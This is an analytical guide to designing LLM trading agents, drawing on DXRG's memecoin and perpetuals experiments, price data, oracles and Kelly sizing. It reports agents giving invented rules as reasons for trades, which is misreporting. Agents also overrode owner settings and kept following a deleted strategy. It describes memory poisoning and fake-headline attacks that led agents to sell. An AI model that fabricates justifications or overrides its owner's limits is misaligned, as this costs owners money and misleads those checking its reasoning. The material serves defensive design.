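| Market | 12 memecoins in Uniswap pools on Base | About 100 perpetuals on Hyperliquid |
| Money | Real ETH, about 5,000 deposited | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, at live prices |
| Agents | 3,505 funded vaults | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
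| Model | Qwen3-235B for every agent | A mix, mostly qwen3.7-plus |
| Schedule | About every five minutes | Every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, hour or four hours, plus triggers the agents set |
| Actions | Exactly one per invocation: buy, sell or observe | Ten tools, with a compulsory closing step |
| Fee | 2.3% per swap | 0.045% to 0.145% per side |
| Activity | 7.5 million invocations, about 300,000 on-chain actions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 completed orders |

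Memecoins are tokens that people buy mainly because other people are talking about them. In DX Terminal Pro, each owner's ETH was in a vault, a smart contract that holds funds and defines what the agent may do with them. Owners could change their instructions, pause the agent, withdraw uninvested ETH or have the agent close all its positions, but they could not choose which token to buy. In DXAP, only 6 of the 19 users had real money at stake.

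DXRG uses the term "operating layer" for everything between the owner's wishes and the settled trade except the model itself: settings, prompt, checks, execution and logs.

### Sliders, strategies and their order of precedence

Owners of both systems had five sliders, each from 1 to 5. In DX Terminal Pro they were Trading Activity, Asset Risk Preference, Trade Size, Holding Style and Diversification. Owners could also write strategies in ordinary language, each with a priority (high, medium or low) and an expiry date. DX Terminal Pro stored all of this on the blockchain and read the latest version before every invocation, so anyone can check what an owner had asked for at the time of a trade.

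A slider mostly works by changing the text of the prompt. The software inserts the slider's value and, at some settings, an extra sentence. If Asset Risk Preference is 4 or 5, the prompt describes newly launched tokens as valid candidates. If it is 1 or 2, the prompt recommends tokens with some track record. If Trading Activity and Holding Style are both high, the prompt includes a note about looking for purchases actively and then holding them patiently.

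All of these were soft instructions, guidance in the prompt that the model could follow, misread or ignore. The maximum trade size was a separate setting, enforced as a hard limit by code outside the model. An owner could set Trade Size to 5, which encouraged the agent to spend nearly all its available ETH, and still cap each trade at 10%. If the model then proposed spending 90%, the code would reject the order.

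Because these instructions can conflict, the prompt ranked them:

1. Hard constraints and the required format of the reply.
2. High-priority strategies that call for a trade now or when a stated condition is met.
3. Medium-priority strategies.
4. The sliders.
5. Low-priority strategies, which count as suggestions.

The prompt also had the model sort every high-priority instruction by type before considering anything else. "Sell 50%" is an immediate action. "Sell if the profit reaches 40%" is a triggered action, so the agent watches for that profit and trades according to its sliders in the meantime. "Only buy ETH" is a restriction, and "never sell ETH" is a hold rule.

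In the template excerpts that DXRG condensed and published, an agent complying with a high-priority restriction should record an observation, which means not trading. Read literally, this rule means that an owner who wrote "avoid new tokens" at high priority would also have stopped the agent from buying old ones. The full template may have dealt with this. A developer can find this sort of side effect by testing one instruction of each type.

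Ranking the instructions was not enough by itself. In an early version, the text allowing high-priority strategies to override the pacing guidance came after that guidance, which still accounted for 68.6% of the agents' decisions not to trade.

### Invented rules

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks before launch. Its developers replayed 3,000 saved market situations with different versions of the prompt, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning.

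In 57% of sell decisions, agents cited rules that appeared nowhere in the prompt, such as "Rule A" or "Hierarchy rule #2". Each prompt included the agent's recent decisions, so an invented rule could reappear there and look like a precedent. These sales were expensive because each swap cost 2.3%. Selling a token and buying it back costs about 4.5% of the money involved.

DXRG made three changes to the wording:

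- It removed language that sounded like a legal code.
- It described previous decisions as a record of what the agent did, not of what it should do.
- It banned named rules and numerical thresholds that were not in the prompt.

Among other changes, the final prompt listed false motives that agents had invented, such as the need to rebuild a cash buffer, and told the agent to do nothing unless it could point to the exact text that justified a trade. After the changes, the share of sell decisions that cited invented rules fell to 3%. DXRG reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

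The repair worked less well with real money. Barton and colleagues report that invented rules or facts appeared in 13.3% of trades early in the live run and 6.1% three weeks later. These figures cover purchases as well as sales, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3%, but the problem clearly continued after launch. DXRG had frozen the prompt by then, so something else must explain the decline. Among decisions not to trade, the share with invented rules or facts stayed between 41% and 54%. An invented reason for doing nothing incurs no fees, but it can make an agent miss a trade the owner wanted.

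### Numbers read as targets

The second fault arose when DXRG tried to make the Trading Activity slider control precisely how often agents traded. For each level of the slider, it added a minimum share of invocations in which the agent should only observe. DXRG meant these numbers as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, the most active setting, then traded in only 8.3% of invocations, compared with 10.7% at level 3 and 12.9% at level 4.

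DXRG solved the problem by replacing the percentages with comparative wording that linked more frequent trading to new evidence in the market, and the trade rate rose with the slider again. The phrase "allocate up to 33%" had caused a similar problem. Some agents took it to mean that each token should make up exactly a third of the portfolio, and traded towards that share at every invocation.

Some agents gave the number of invocations since their last trade as a reason to trade again. DXRG added a sentence explaining that the five-minute interval between invocations was not a market signal, and removed repeated observations from the agents' record of past decisions. These changes reduced the behaviour in the samples DXRG checked.

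Other research supports the point that numbers in a prompt influence a model beyond their intended meaning. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied how irrelevant numbers shift a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those usually used for trading. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) looks for the same bias by changing one number in a prompt from low to high.

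An agent that goes right up to a limit may still have understood it correctly. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to build stock portfolios with at most 10% in any one company. None of the 90 proposed portfolios exceeded the cap, and in 24 of them the largest holding was exactly 10%. The models may have anchored on that figure, or they may have rated one stock highly enough to buy the maximum. A developer could test for anchoring by raising the cap to 12% and checking whether holdings with no special merit grow too.

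DXRG kept some numbers in the final version of its prompt, such as a waiting period of about 40 minutes between selling a token and buying it back. DXRG intended this as a rule. Numbers cause trouble when the developer means them only as a rough indication but the agent treats them as rules.

### How well the sliders worked

DXRG used the same prompt template and model for the whole 21 days, so the live results show how the finished design behaved. Trade frequency rose from 2.8% of invocations at the lowest Trading Activity setting to 16.8% at the highest. Trade Size had an even clearer effect, as agents spent about 2% of their available ETH per purchase at level 1 and about 95% at level 5. Holding Style and Diversification had weaker effects in the intended direction, partly because other safety rules in the prompt affected the same decisions.

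The levels were in the right order, but these results don't show that they matched what owners expected. The software called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour, or 288 to 360 times a day. An agent on the lowest setting traded on 2.8% of calls, which works out at eight to ten trades a day, and one on the highest traded on 16.8%, or 48 to 60 trades a day. An owner who chose 1 out of 5 might have had one trade a week in mind. A slider labelled in trades per day would have revealed such a misunderstanding before it cost the owner money.

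### Concrete and vague instructions

When DX Terminal Pro opened, DXRG asked in its announcement whether the people who wrote the best strategies would win. *Operating-Layer Controls* partly answers this question, reporting that owners whose instructions contained exit conditions or changes to parameters finished in profit 4.2 times as often as owners who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Barton and colleagues later describe this figure as a comparison with "the median", which is harder to interpret, so the original wording is the better guide. The 87 owners who configured their agents through the sliders and strategy form but never used the chat also did well, with 41% making a profit, compared with 16.2% of all vaults.

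DXRG did not assign instructions at random, so its results cannot establish that concrete instructions make money. The owners who wrote them probably differed in other ways. Someone who thinks of an exit condition may have traded for years, checked the account more often or avoided the riskiest tokens. Profits could also have led owners to write more concrete instructions. An owner who is already 50% ahead has a good reason to write "sell if the gain falls to 30%", while one who is far behind may just ask the agent to find winners.

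In DXRG's data, vaults with mostly Chinese strategy text were profitable more often than those with mostly English text. The model came from a Chinese company, so better comprehension of Chinese might explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in how active the owners were and how specific their strategies were. DXRG accepts that it can't separate these causes. The 4.2 figure needs the same caution, and the 87 owners are a small group identified only in hindsight.

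Exit conditions could still plausibly have helped. Most vaults lost money, so an instruction to sell after a gain would have locked in some temporary profits, even if the agent was no better at choosing tokens. This fits with *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of stock-trading agents in which rules in the prompt changed how much the agents invested but not what they bought. A fair test would randomly assign agents with identical settings a vague or a concrete version of the same wish and run them through the same market.

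Vague instructions may also lose influence over time. Safder, Gull and colleagues (*FinPersona-Bench*, 2026) gave 18 models mandates such as "preserve capital" and had each trade a single asset for 200 simulated days. They translated the mandates into target cash shares of 100%, 50% and 20%, which average 57%. In a flat market, agents given the mandate only at the start held an average of 35.6% in cash, while those given it again at every step held 49.4%.

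Repetition helped the cautious agents in 17 of the 18 models but hurt the aggressive agents in 16. Repeatedly telling the aggressive agents to trade decisively led them to trade when there was nothing to trade on. Safder and colleagues attribute the drift to mandates losing influence as market information accumulates. But they also describe the first type of agent as stateless, responding only to its fixed instructions and the current observation, so it's not obvious that anything was accumulating in its prompt. The effect of repetition is better supported than their explanation for the drift. This effect matters for systems like DX Terminal Pro, which rebuilds the whole prompt about every five minutes, so an owner who writes "be aggressive" is repeating it roughly 300 times a day.

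### When the text and the slider disagree

An owner might set the activity slider to 1, the lowest level, and then write "trade constantly, never miss a move". In DX Terminal Pro, agents on that setting with insistent text like this traded in 3.95% of invocations, 2.6 times the 1.51% rate for those without it. The slider still had more effect than the text, since 3.95% is less than a quarter of the rate at level 5. Barton and colleagues therefore fairly describe the text's influence as bounded by the slider.

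In DXAP, strategy text routinely overrode the frequency slider, and agents traded far more often than their owners had set. Barton and colleagues don't report how often this happened or establish why two systems with nearly the same sliders behaved in opposite ways.

The difference may come from the order of precedence. In DX Terminal Pro, high-priority text outranked the sliders only if it called for a particular trade, either immediately or under a stated condition. "Trade constantly" does neither, so the rule did not clearly allow it to override the slider. DXAP agents could also set triggers that started extra turns, which gave strongly worded instructions another way to increase trading. But the systems used different models and traded in different markets, and nobody has tested these explanations separately.

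Either outcome can be reasonable, as long as the developer has chosen it and the owner knows about it. Barton and colleagues point out that owners see a slider as a commitment. If a low activity setting is meant as a promise, the reliable way to keep it is to count trades in code and refuse the fourth one of the day, regardless of the text. The developer can also check for contradictions before the agent starts. An owner who writes "never sell" and chooses the shortest holding style has given instructions that no model can reconcile, so the software can prompt the owner to choose one.

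### Rewriting a vague mandate

An owner with $10,000 in USDC might write, "Outperform the market, but be careful, and don't hang on to losers." DXRG treats a request to outperform as incomplete if it has no list of tokens, exit rule or limit on risk. To fill these gaps, the developer needs conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false from balances, prices and the time.

Cai and colleagues show how an instruction such as "be careful" can be turned into numerical limits. Their software translates "conservative" into at most 5% in any one stock, at most 30 stocks and 10% in cash. "Balanced" allows 10% per stock and "aggressive" 25%. A language model converts freer descriptions, such as "a cautious retiree", into the same kind of limits and gives a confidence rating. If the rating is low or the description is contradictory, the software flags the problem and uses the balanced limits.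 That fallback could double the permitted holding in any one stock for a cautious retiree whose description was unclear, so with real money it would be safer to ask the owner and wait for an answer.

Exit rules can be just as explicit. Alpha Arena required every trade to have a target price, a stop price at which to accept the loss, and a condition that would cancel the plan. In Nof1's example, Claude bought bitcoin exposure at about $108,000 with a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. It kept to the plan through 443 evaluations over almost 16 hours, until the price reached the target and the position closed automatically.

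Here is one possible rewrite of the owner's sentence. The figures are illustrative, and the owner would have to approve them.

| The owner's words | Checkable version | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| "Outperform the market" | After 90 days and all costs, the account is worth more than a half-ETH, half-USDC portfolio bought on day one | The developer's scoring program |
| "The market" | Hold only ETH, a bitcoin-backed token and USDC, and never borrow | Hard limit |
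| "Be careful" | Make no purchase that takes ETH or the bitcoin token above 30% of the account, and no more than three purchases a day | Hard limit |
| "Be careful" | If the account falls below $9,000, sell everything for USDC, stop and notify the owner | Code outside the model |
| "Don't hang on to losers" | If selling a holding would bring in 8% less than it cost, sell all of it | Code outside the model, repeated in the prompt |
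| Nothing stated | Choose which of the two tokens to buy, and when | The model, guided by sliders and strategy text |

The prompt no longer includes the word "outperform" because it doesn't specify what the agent should do at a given moment, though the developer can still use it to judge the results. The 30% limit should be in the prompt as well as the code, so that the model doesn't keep proposing trades that the code will reject. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* also recommends setting limits on cash and exposure in both places. Since "up to 33%" turned into a target, the prompt should add that holding less than 30%, or nothing, is fine.

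It should also cover the opposite risk, that an agent with many limits stops trading. *LiveMACE* (2026), another test of trading agents, puts hard constraints first in its rules but discourages agents from staying inactive merely to avoid breaking them. It accepts inactivity as a deliberate decision to protect capital. Our owner might be content with 90 days in USDC or might consider it a failure, and we can't tell which from the original sentence.

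Once the conditions are numbers, the developer can check whether they fit together. With both tokens at their limits, the agent has $6,000 invested, and an 8% loss on each costs $480. If it reinvests up to the limits and both tokens lose another 8%, the account falls to about $9,063 before gas fees. Two such losses would bring the agent close to shutting down, which the owner may find too strict. Actual losses could be larger, because a price can fall well past 8% before a sale goes through.

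Rules like these control losses but do not produce profits. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined 2,627 positions taken by four agents that their own company, Hygentra, runs. The agents declared a stop for each position, and 97.5% of gross losses stayed within those stops. One of the four still lost money on its average trade. Only 18% of the positions involved real orders, so the 97.5% figure is weak evidence of how well stops hold when a market is falling fast.

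The rewrite can also show that two of the owner's wishes conflict. If ETH and the bitcoin token both doubled, an agent that had invested up to its limits at the start would turn $10,000 into $16,000. That is more than the $15,000 from the half-ETH portfolio, but less than the $20,000 from simply buying ETH. If the owner meant ETH by "the market", they have to accept a higher limit or a different benchmark, and should choose before funding the agent.

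## Choosing what market data the agent sees

An agent that follows its owner's instructions exactly can still make a bad trade if the price in its prompt is wrong. That price passes through several programs between the blockchain and the model, and a fault in any of them can delay it, lose it or replace it with a false one. The developer also decides which prices the model sees and in what order, and these choices affect what the agent buys.

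### Nodes and indexers

The agent's software gets its data from a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the blockchain and answers requests about it. To find the price of ETH in the earlier pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, the software divides the USDC reserve by the ETH reserve. Its request for the reserves must also specify a block. The ethereum.org page *JSON-RPC API* lists the options, including the latest block, the latest finalised block and a pending state that includes transactions still waiting to be added to a block.

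The latest block is the most current but the least certain, because the network sometimes replaces recent blocks with competing ones. Such a reorganisation can remove a purchase that had raised the price. *Post-Pectra Effects on Ethereum* measured a reorganisation rate of 0.1121% after a 2025 upgrade, down from 0.1224%. At 7,200 blocks a day, the lower rate means about eight reorganisations a day.

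DX Terminal Pro ran on Base, a network that produces its own blocks and later posts them to Ethereum. On such networks, an operator called the sequencer orders the transactions. Arbitrum's *Finality and chain reorganizations* describes the sequencer's quick confirmation as a promise that Ethereum does not yet back. Base rarely breaks that promise. Its *Transaction Finality* puts the share of transactions ever affected by a reorganisation below 0.00000002%. Full finality on Base takes about 20 minutes, so an agent that used only finalised prices would trade on prices that old. It makes more sense for the agent to read prices from the latest block and wait for finality only in cases such as a large deposit it is about to spend.

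On 5 November 2026, Base began producing a block every 200 milliseconds, ten times as fast as before. Quicknode's *Base Denim and Flashblocks Migration* (2026) warns developers to review any limit that they count in blocks. For example, a rule that rejects prices more than 150 blocks old used to accept prices up to five minutes old, but now accepts them only up to 30 seconds old. Timestamps are still in whole seconds, so several blocks can have the same timestamp, and the software needs the block number to tell which price is newer. Software that requests the pending state now receives the latest block instead, without an error message.

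The model's delay can matter more than any of this. If the model takes 30 seconds to reply, Base produces 150 blocks while it runs, so the software should read the price again before signing.

Calculating figures such as 24-hour volume requires thousands of past trades, which usually come from an indexer, a service that copies blockchain data into database tables. Dune, an analytics company, reported two faults in 2026. In May, it missed a reorganisation on the Ink network and stored the discarded version of a block. In June, according to Dune's *Ethereum data is stale* (2026), some of its Ethereum tables stopped updating for about an hour, including the logs in which contracts record events such as swaps. The transactions table was unaffected, so a program that checked only that table would have missed the fault. Few agents trade directly on Dune's data, but other indexers can fail in the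 same ways. A developer can catch these faults by comparing each recent block's hash with a node's and checking the age of the newest row in every table the agent uses.

### Oracle prices

An agent can also take its price from an oracle. Chainlink, a large oracle network, combines prices from many sources and publishes the result on the blockchain. According to Chainlink, a feed updates only when the price has moved by more than a set threshold or when a timer called the heartbeat runs out. Chainlink gives a threshold of 0.5% for ETH in dollars, so if the last update was $3,000, the market price can approach $3,015 before the threshold triggers an update. An agent that compares the feed with a pool price of $3,012 may see a 0.4% profit that doesn't exist. Combining feeds can make the error larger. If the dollar prices of ETH and bitcoin can each be 0.5% out, the price of ETH in bitcoin can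 be about 1% out.

An old timestamp doesn't always mean a fault, because some feeds have heartbeats of several hours and may not update sooner in a calm market. Chainlink advises developers to compare the time of the last update with the feed's heartbeat, and to pause or switch to another mode if the update is late. The developer also has to change the software's time limit when the heartbeat changes. In April 2026, Chainlink's *Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds* (2026) announced shorter heartbeats for nine feeds. Software that kept the old limits would then have accepted prices from a stalled feed for too long.

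An oracle can also return a number when it has no valid price. Robinhood's *Oracles and Price Feeds* says that the oracle for a token pauses during a corporate action, such as a stock split, but may still return a value. The document tells developers to treat the price as temporarily unavailable, not as zero. Its sample code also rejects prices while the sequencer is down and for a grace period after it restarts.

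The prompt should clearly mark missing market data. In the published excerpts of DX Terminal Pro's template, the software omits a token's price change when it has no value to show, and the model may not notice the gap. The words "price unavailable" would be clearer. Code outside the model can then refuse any trade in that token until a fresh price arrives.

### Manipulated prices

A pool's price is always current, but anyone with enough money can move it. Doubling the price in this pool takes about 1.24 million USDC. An attacker doesn't need to own that much, because a flash loan lets them borrow the money and repay it within a single transaction. Chaos Labs gives the example of Mango Markets, a trading platform that lost all its assets to an attacker who had inflated a price.

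The usual defence is a time-weighted average price, which weights each price by how long it lasted. Uniswap's *Price Oracles* describes how version 3 of the exchange calculates it. The pool keeps a running total that grows every second by the current price's position on a logarithmic scale. To get an average, the software subtracts the total at the start of a period from the total at the end, divides by the number of seconds and converts the result back to a price, which is the geometric mean for the period.

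Suppose an attacker pushes the price from 3,000 to 6,000 and it stays there for one Ethereum block, or 12 seconds. Chaos Labs reports that most DeFi applications average over 30 minutes, which is 1,800 seconds. The average is then

3,000^(1,788/1,800) × 6,000^(12/1,800) ≈ 3,014

The pool price has doubled, but the average has risen by less than 0.5%. A shorter period gives much less protection, while a longer one responds slowly to a real crash:

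| Price in the pool | Current price | 1-minute average | 30-minute average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000, then 6,000 for the last 12 seconds | 6,000 | 3,446 | 3,014 |
| 3,000, then 2,400 for the last five minutes | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,890 |

In the second case, an agent that valued its ETH at the 30-minute average would overvalue it by 20%. The average is therefore more useful as a check than as a price. The software can block trades when the current price is, say, more than 5% away from the average. That rule would also stop the agent from selling in a real crash, so the developer may want to apply it only to purchases.

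Such a check also needs testing. Beefy, a DeFi investment service, accepted deposits only when the price was close to its average. The security company Zellic's audit *Price deviation for calm period detection is done by exponentiating, not multiplying* describes a critical error in the calculation. Feeding the software a few false prices before launch is an easy way to look for this kind of mistake.

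Averages can also be manipulated. Uniswap points out that a validator who controls two blocks in a row can raise the price in the first and restore it in the second, before any arbitrageur can trade. The only cost is the pool's fee on each trade, about $7,500 in total for the spike above. RareSkills' *What exactly is “price” in Uniswap?* adds that a well-funded attacker can hold the price of a thinly traded asset away from its true value long enough to move the average, which makes small tokens the hardest to protect. Uniswap's fourth version, which DX Terminal Pro used, has no built-in average. A developer has to calculate one from past trades or use a pool with an added component, such as the one OpenZeppelin publishes.

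Comparing several price sources can catch errors that averaging doesn't. If the pool's price is 6,000 while an oracle and another exchange both give 3,000, the software can reject the pool's figure. The sources have to be independent, so two websites that republish the same feed count as one.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that both tracked where information came from and confirmed it with a second source. None of the seven designs with public code could place real orders, so the missing safeguards are less surprising than in a product. More worryingly, in the paper's experiment, three language models from 2026 each sold an entire position after reading one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000.

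### Which assets the prompt displays

Even when every price is correct, a prompt can't always show every asset. DXAP's agents could trade about 100 assets, but the market summary in their prompts displayed only nine: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the highest volume. According to Barton and colleagues, 46.5% of new positions were in displayed assets, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had chosen at random.

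This comparison can't show that the display caused the choices, because an agent might favour big gainers wherever it found them. Barton and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off. If a school gives extra lessons to pupils who score below 50 in a test, those who scored 49 and 50 probably have about the same ability, so a sudden gap in their later results is probably due to the lessons.

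In DXAP, the prompt's list of gainers showed only the top three. Market conditions were statistically the same for assets on either side of this cut-off, but agents opened 290 positions in third-ranked assets and 160 in fourth-ranked ones. After allowing for agents' general preference for higher ranks, being listed increased the number of positions opened by an estimated factor of 1.75, with an uncertainty interval from 1.49 to 2.06. This is the best causal evidence in DXRG's live data, but it applies only near the cut-off, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents would have bought the top gainer if the prompt had hidden it.

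There is no sign that the list of gainers led agents to better trades. Such a list makes it easy to buy assets that have already risen, and agents were 2.46 times as likely as chance to enter an asset that had risen by more than 0.75% in the past hour. The average return was 1.37% in the four hours before a position opened and a statistically indistinguishable from zero −0.07% in the four hours after.

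A developer could display every permitted asset, as DX Terminal Pro did with its 12 tokens, but the order of the list may then affect what the agent picks. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research in which models choosing between two investments were influenced by which came first. Shuffling the list each time the agent runs would at least stop the order from always favouring the same asset. Developers also need to choose information well rather than just add more of it. In one of DXRG's tests, 770,000 tokens of extra text (a token here is a fragment of a word) made no measurable difference to the models' top picks.

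A token's name can also influence whether a model chooses it. DXRG rebuilt past market situations and swapped 383 names among the memecoins in 18,560 model calls. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even though their explanations cited market data. The software could prevent this by replacing token names with neutral labels such as "asset 7" in both the market data and the owner's instructions.

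### The order and meaning of the data

Nof1's Alpha Arena provides evidence from outside DXRG that layout matters. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and included a note saying so. Several models still read the list the other way round, which would make a falling price look like a rising one. Nof1 solved the problem by reversing the list. Models also behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, until Nof1 clarified the terms.

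Under a heading for four-hour data, one of Nof1's published prompts gives bitcoin's current volume as 5.495 and its average volume as 5,047.135. The two figures probably cover periods of different lengths, but an agent could take them to mean that trading had almost stopped. Labelling each number with its period and unit would remove the ambiguity.

*Operating-Layer Controls* reports that in DXRG's pre-launch tests, agents cited the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" in 3% of their reasoning traces when it was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt. After DXRG moved it to the first paragraph, with no change to the model or the market, agents cited it in 74% of traces.

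The agents' behaviour was also a problem, since they saw price movements but declined to trade because of the cost. Fees were the leading reason they gave in 32.5% of decisions to do nothing, though citing a fee doesn't prove that it decided the matter. DXRG then showed the fee alongside these tokens' typical daily price movement of 10% to 50%, and the share fell below 10%.

The new wording helped agents to see the fee in proportion, but it may have made trading look too attractive. A token that typically moves 30% a day can fall by 30% as easily as rise. DXRG measured whether agents stopped refusing trades over fees, but not whether the extra trades made money. It would be more useful to tell agents that a token has to rise by about 4.8% to break even after the fees on buying and selling it. Alpha Arena's agents had the opposite problem in early runs, when they took many tiny profits that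 fees wiped out.

### The eliminated token

Some data is misleading unless the agent also knows the market's rules. DX Terminal Pro periodically eliminated the token with the lowest total market value. It used the money in that token's pool to buy the leading token, and compensated the eliminated token's holders from a reserve in proportion to their holdings. A token's price could therefore collapse shortly before its holders received a payment that the price chart didn't show.

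When this happened to a token called DOGPANTS during pre-launch testing, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours. The prompt described the crash first, and the agents treated it as proof that their reasons for buying had been wrong. Selling was an understandable response to that emphasis, but it could mean giving up the compensation and paying a 2.3% fee.

DXRG rewrote this part of the prompt so that the compensation came before the crash. The new text was almost a direct copy of the published rules and left the decision to the agent instead of telling it to hold. The share of capital that agents in the affected test group put into tokens then rose from 42.9% to 78.0%, the largest single change in the pre-launch tests.

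The rise shows that the prompt's description of eliminations had discouraged agents from investing. They didn't necessarily earn more, since an agent can also lose money by investing too much. Whether to hold a token depends on the size of the compensation. If a sale would bring in 0.20 ETH after fees, the agent should hold if the compensation is worth 0.50 ETH and sell if it is worth 0.10 ETH. The published excerpts of the final prompt give the time of the next elimination, the tokens at risk and the right to compensation, but no estimate of the amount. Where the software can calculate an estimate, it should put it next to the price.

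### What the agent remembers

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to include anything it needs from earlier ones. The most useful information to carry over is about trades that are still open. Alpha Arena's prompts contained no history of past decisions, but they listed each open position with its entry price and exit plan, so a model could follow that plan.

Free-form notes are less reliable. Nof1 reports that GPT-5 couldn't work out how to apply a phrase from its own earlier plan. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and recorded a target of "+0.5% (4,477.47)", although 0.5% above the purchase price is about 4,486. It later detected the discrepancy and held the position instead of taking the profit. If ordinary code calculates such figures when the trade opens, the model doesn't have to reinterpret them later.

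DXRG similarly concluded that searching old text for relevant passages in DX Terminal Pro often made agents more likely to invent things, because the market and their owners' instructions had changed since the text was written. DXRG gave the agents a short, structured memory of recent actions, with their times and details. Balances and purchase prices came from separate records.

In DXAP, agents could write their own notes, and those that did so more often tended to have worse results. The correlation was weak (−0.200) but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), and it doesn't show that writing notes caused losses. Losing agents may have had more to write about, or the most active agents may have written more and paid more in fees.

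But the notes had visible faults. Agents recorded income from hourly payments on perpetuals, although the simulated accounts never paid any. About two-thirds of the 77,269 memory operations were attempts to condense the notes, and 40% of those attempts made the file longer. One agent kept following a strategy that its owner had deleted.

An attacker could also plant false memories. *TradeTrap* (2025) simulates this by adding fabricated trades to the files where agents store their positions, so that an agent believes it has sold one stock and bought another. An on-chain agent can avoid being misled this way because its real balances are public. The software should read those balances from the blockchain at every invocation and use them whenever they differ from the agent's notes.

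## Setting trade size, leverage and exits

Even an agent with accurate prices and clear instructions will be wrong about many of its trades. The cost of those mistakes depends on each trade's size, its leverage and when the agent exits.

### The Kelly fraction

The logarithmic objective described earlier leads to a formula for trade size. Suppose an agent keeps a fraction f of its account in ETH and the rest in cash, and trades often enough to hold f steady. Let μ be the yearly return it expects from ETH above the return on cash, and σ the yearly volatility of ETH. For a small gain or loss x, the logarithm of 1 + x is about x − x²/2. Over a year, the x terms add up to fμ on average and the x² terms to about f²σ². The account's average logarithmic growth, above cash, is therefore

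g = fμ − ½f²σ²

The second term is the cost of volatility: an account that gains 10% and then loses 10% ends 1% down. This cost rises with the square of the stake, so beyond some point a larger stake slows growth. Growth is fastest where the slope, μ − fσ², is zero:

f* = μ/σ²

John Kelly worked out the Kelly fraction for gambling in 1956. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (1997) describes using it first for card counting and later for trading securities.

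If the agent expects ETH to return 20% more than cash, with a volatility of 80%, the fraction is 0.20/0.64, or 31% of the account. The account then grows 3.1% a year faster than cash. At twice that stake the extra growth is zero, and above that the account tends to shrink, even though ETH has a positive expected return.

But the agent has only an estimate of μ. The table shows how an account grows if it sizes its position on an estimate of 20% when the true value is different.

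| True excess return | Full Kelly (31% in ETH) | Half Kelly (16% in ETH) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3.1% | +2.3% |
| 10% | 0.0% | +0.8% |
| 5% | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| 0% | −3.1% | −0.8% |

If the true return is 5%, the agent should hold only 8% of its account in ETH, and its 31% stake has negative expected growth. An error of this size is normal. The standard error of an average return is σ divided by the square root of the number of years of data, so a 20% estimate from four years of prices would have a standard error of 40 percentage points.

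Misjudging volatility can also lead an investor to stake too much. In *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) simulate a stock that either rises by 50% or falls by a third in each round. An investor who believes that it either triples or falls by two-thirds would stake 46% of their money instead of the correct 20%. With the paper's settings, that portfolio grows more slowly than one that holds only bonds.

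### Why practitioners bet less

Many practitioners stake half the Kelly fraction. In the table, this reduces growth by a quarter if the estimated return is right, and the account still breaks even if the true return is a quarter of the estimate.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) treats the reduction as a correction for noisy estimates. A strategy that looks good in past data usually owes part of its result to luck, so the developer should shrink the estimated return towards zero. The right multiple of the Kelly fraction is

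s² / (s² + τ²)

where s measures how widely true returns vary between strategies and τ is the standard error of the estimate. If s is 20 percentage points and τ is 40, the multiple is one-fifth, and the agent should put about 6% of its account in ETH. Cutting the expected return from 20% to 4% and staking the full Kelly fraction on that gives the same answer. A developer whose software already shrinks its forecasts doesn't need to cut the stake again, though doing both errs on the safe side.

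Half Kelly is right only if s and τ are equal, and an agent with a short record may need a much smaller multiple. The formula also assumes that the average strategy earns the same as cash, but in a market with high fees it probably earns less.

Bad luck is a second reason to bet less, and it applies even when the odds are known exactly. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, the results were:

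| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Worst final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that lost at least half the money | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Runs that grew more than a hundredfold | 16.6% | 0.1% |

An owner could reasonably prefer either column. *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (Markov, 2025) shows that half Kelly is the best choice for someone who wants to maximise the average of logarithmic wealth minus half its variance. Markov recommends even less leverage when the expected return is uncertain, and less still over longer periods.

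### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

Whatever multiple the developer chooses, the stake should fall as volatility rises, but in DXAP it didn't. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by the asset's volatility over the 24 hours before entry. Volatility in the most volatile group was 5.7 times that in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in all six. The median position was larger in the most volatile group, at $5,000 compared with $3,500 in the calmest.

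On a $10,000 account, the $3,500 position would be a full Kelly stake if the agent expected an excess return of about 3% a year. For the $5,000 position to be one, the agent would have to expect about 134% a year, but DXRG found no sign that its agents could predict prices.

At a leverage of 5, the money backing a position is 20% of its value. DXAP's simulator liquidated a position when that backing fell to 0.4%, so the price had to move about 19.6% against the agent. The table converts this distance into daily standard deviations, which are the hourly figures multiplied by the square root of 24. The last column is a suggested alternative.

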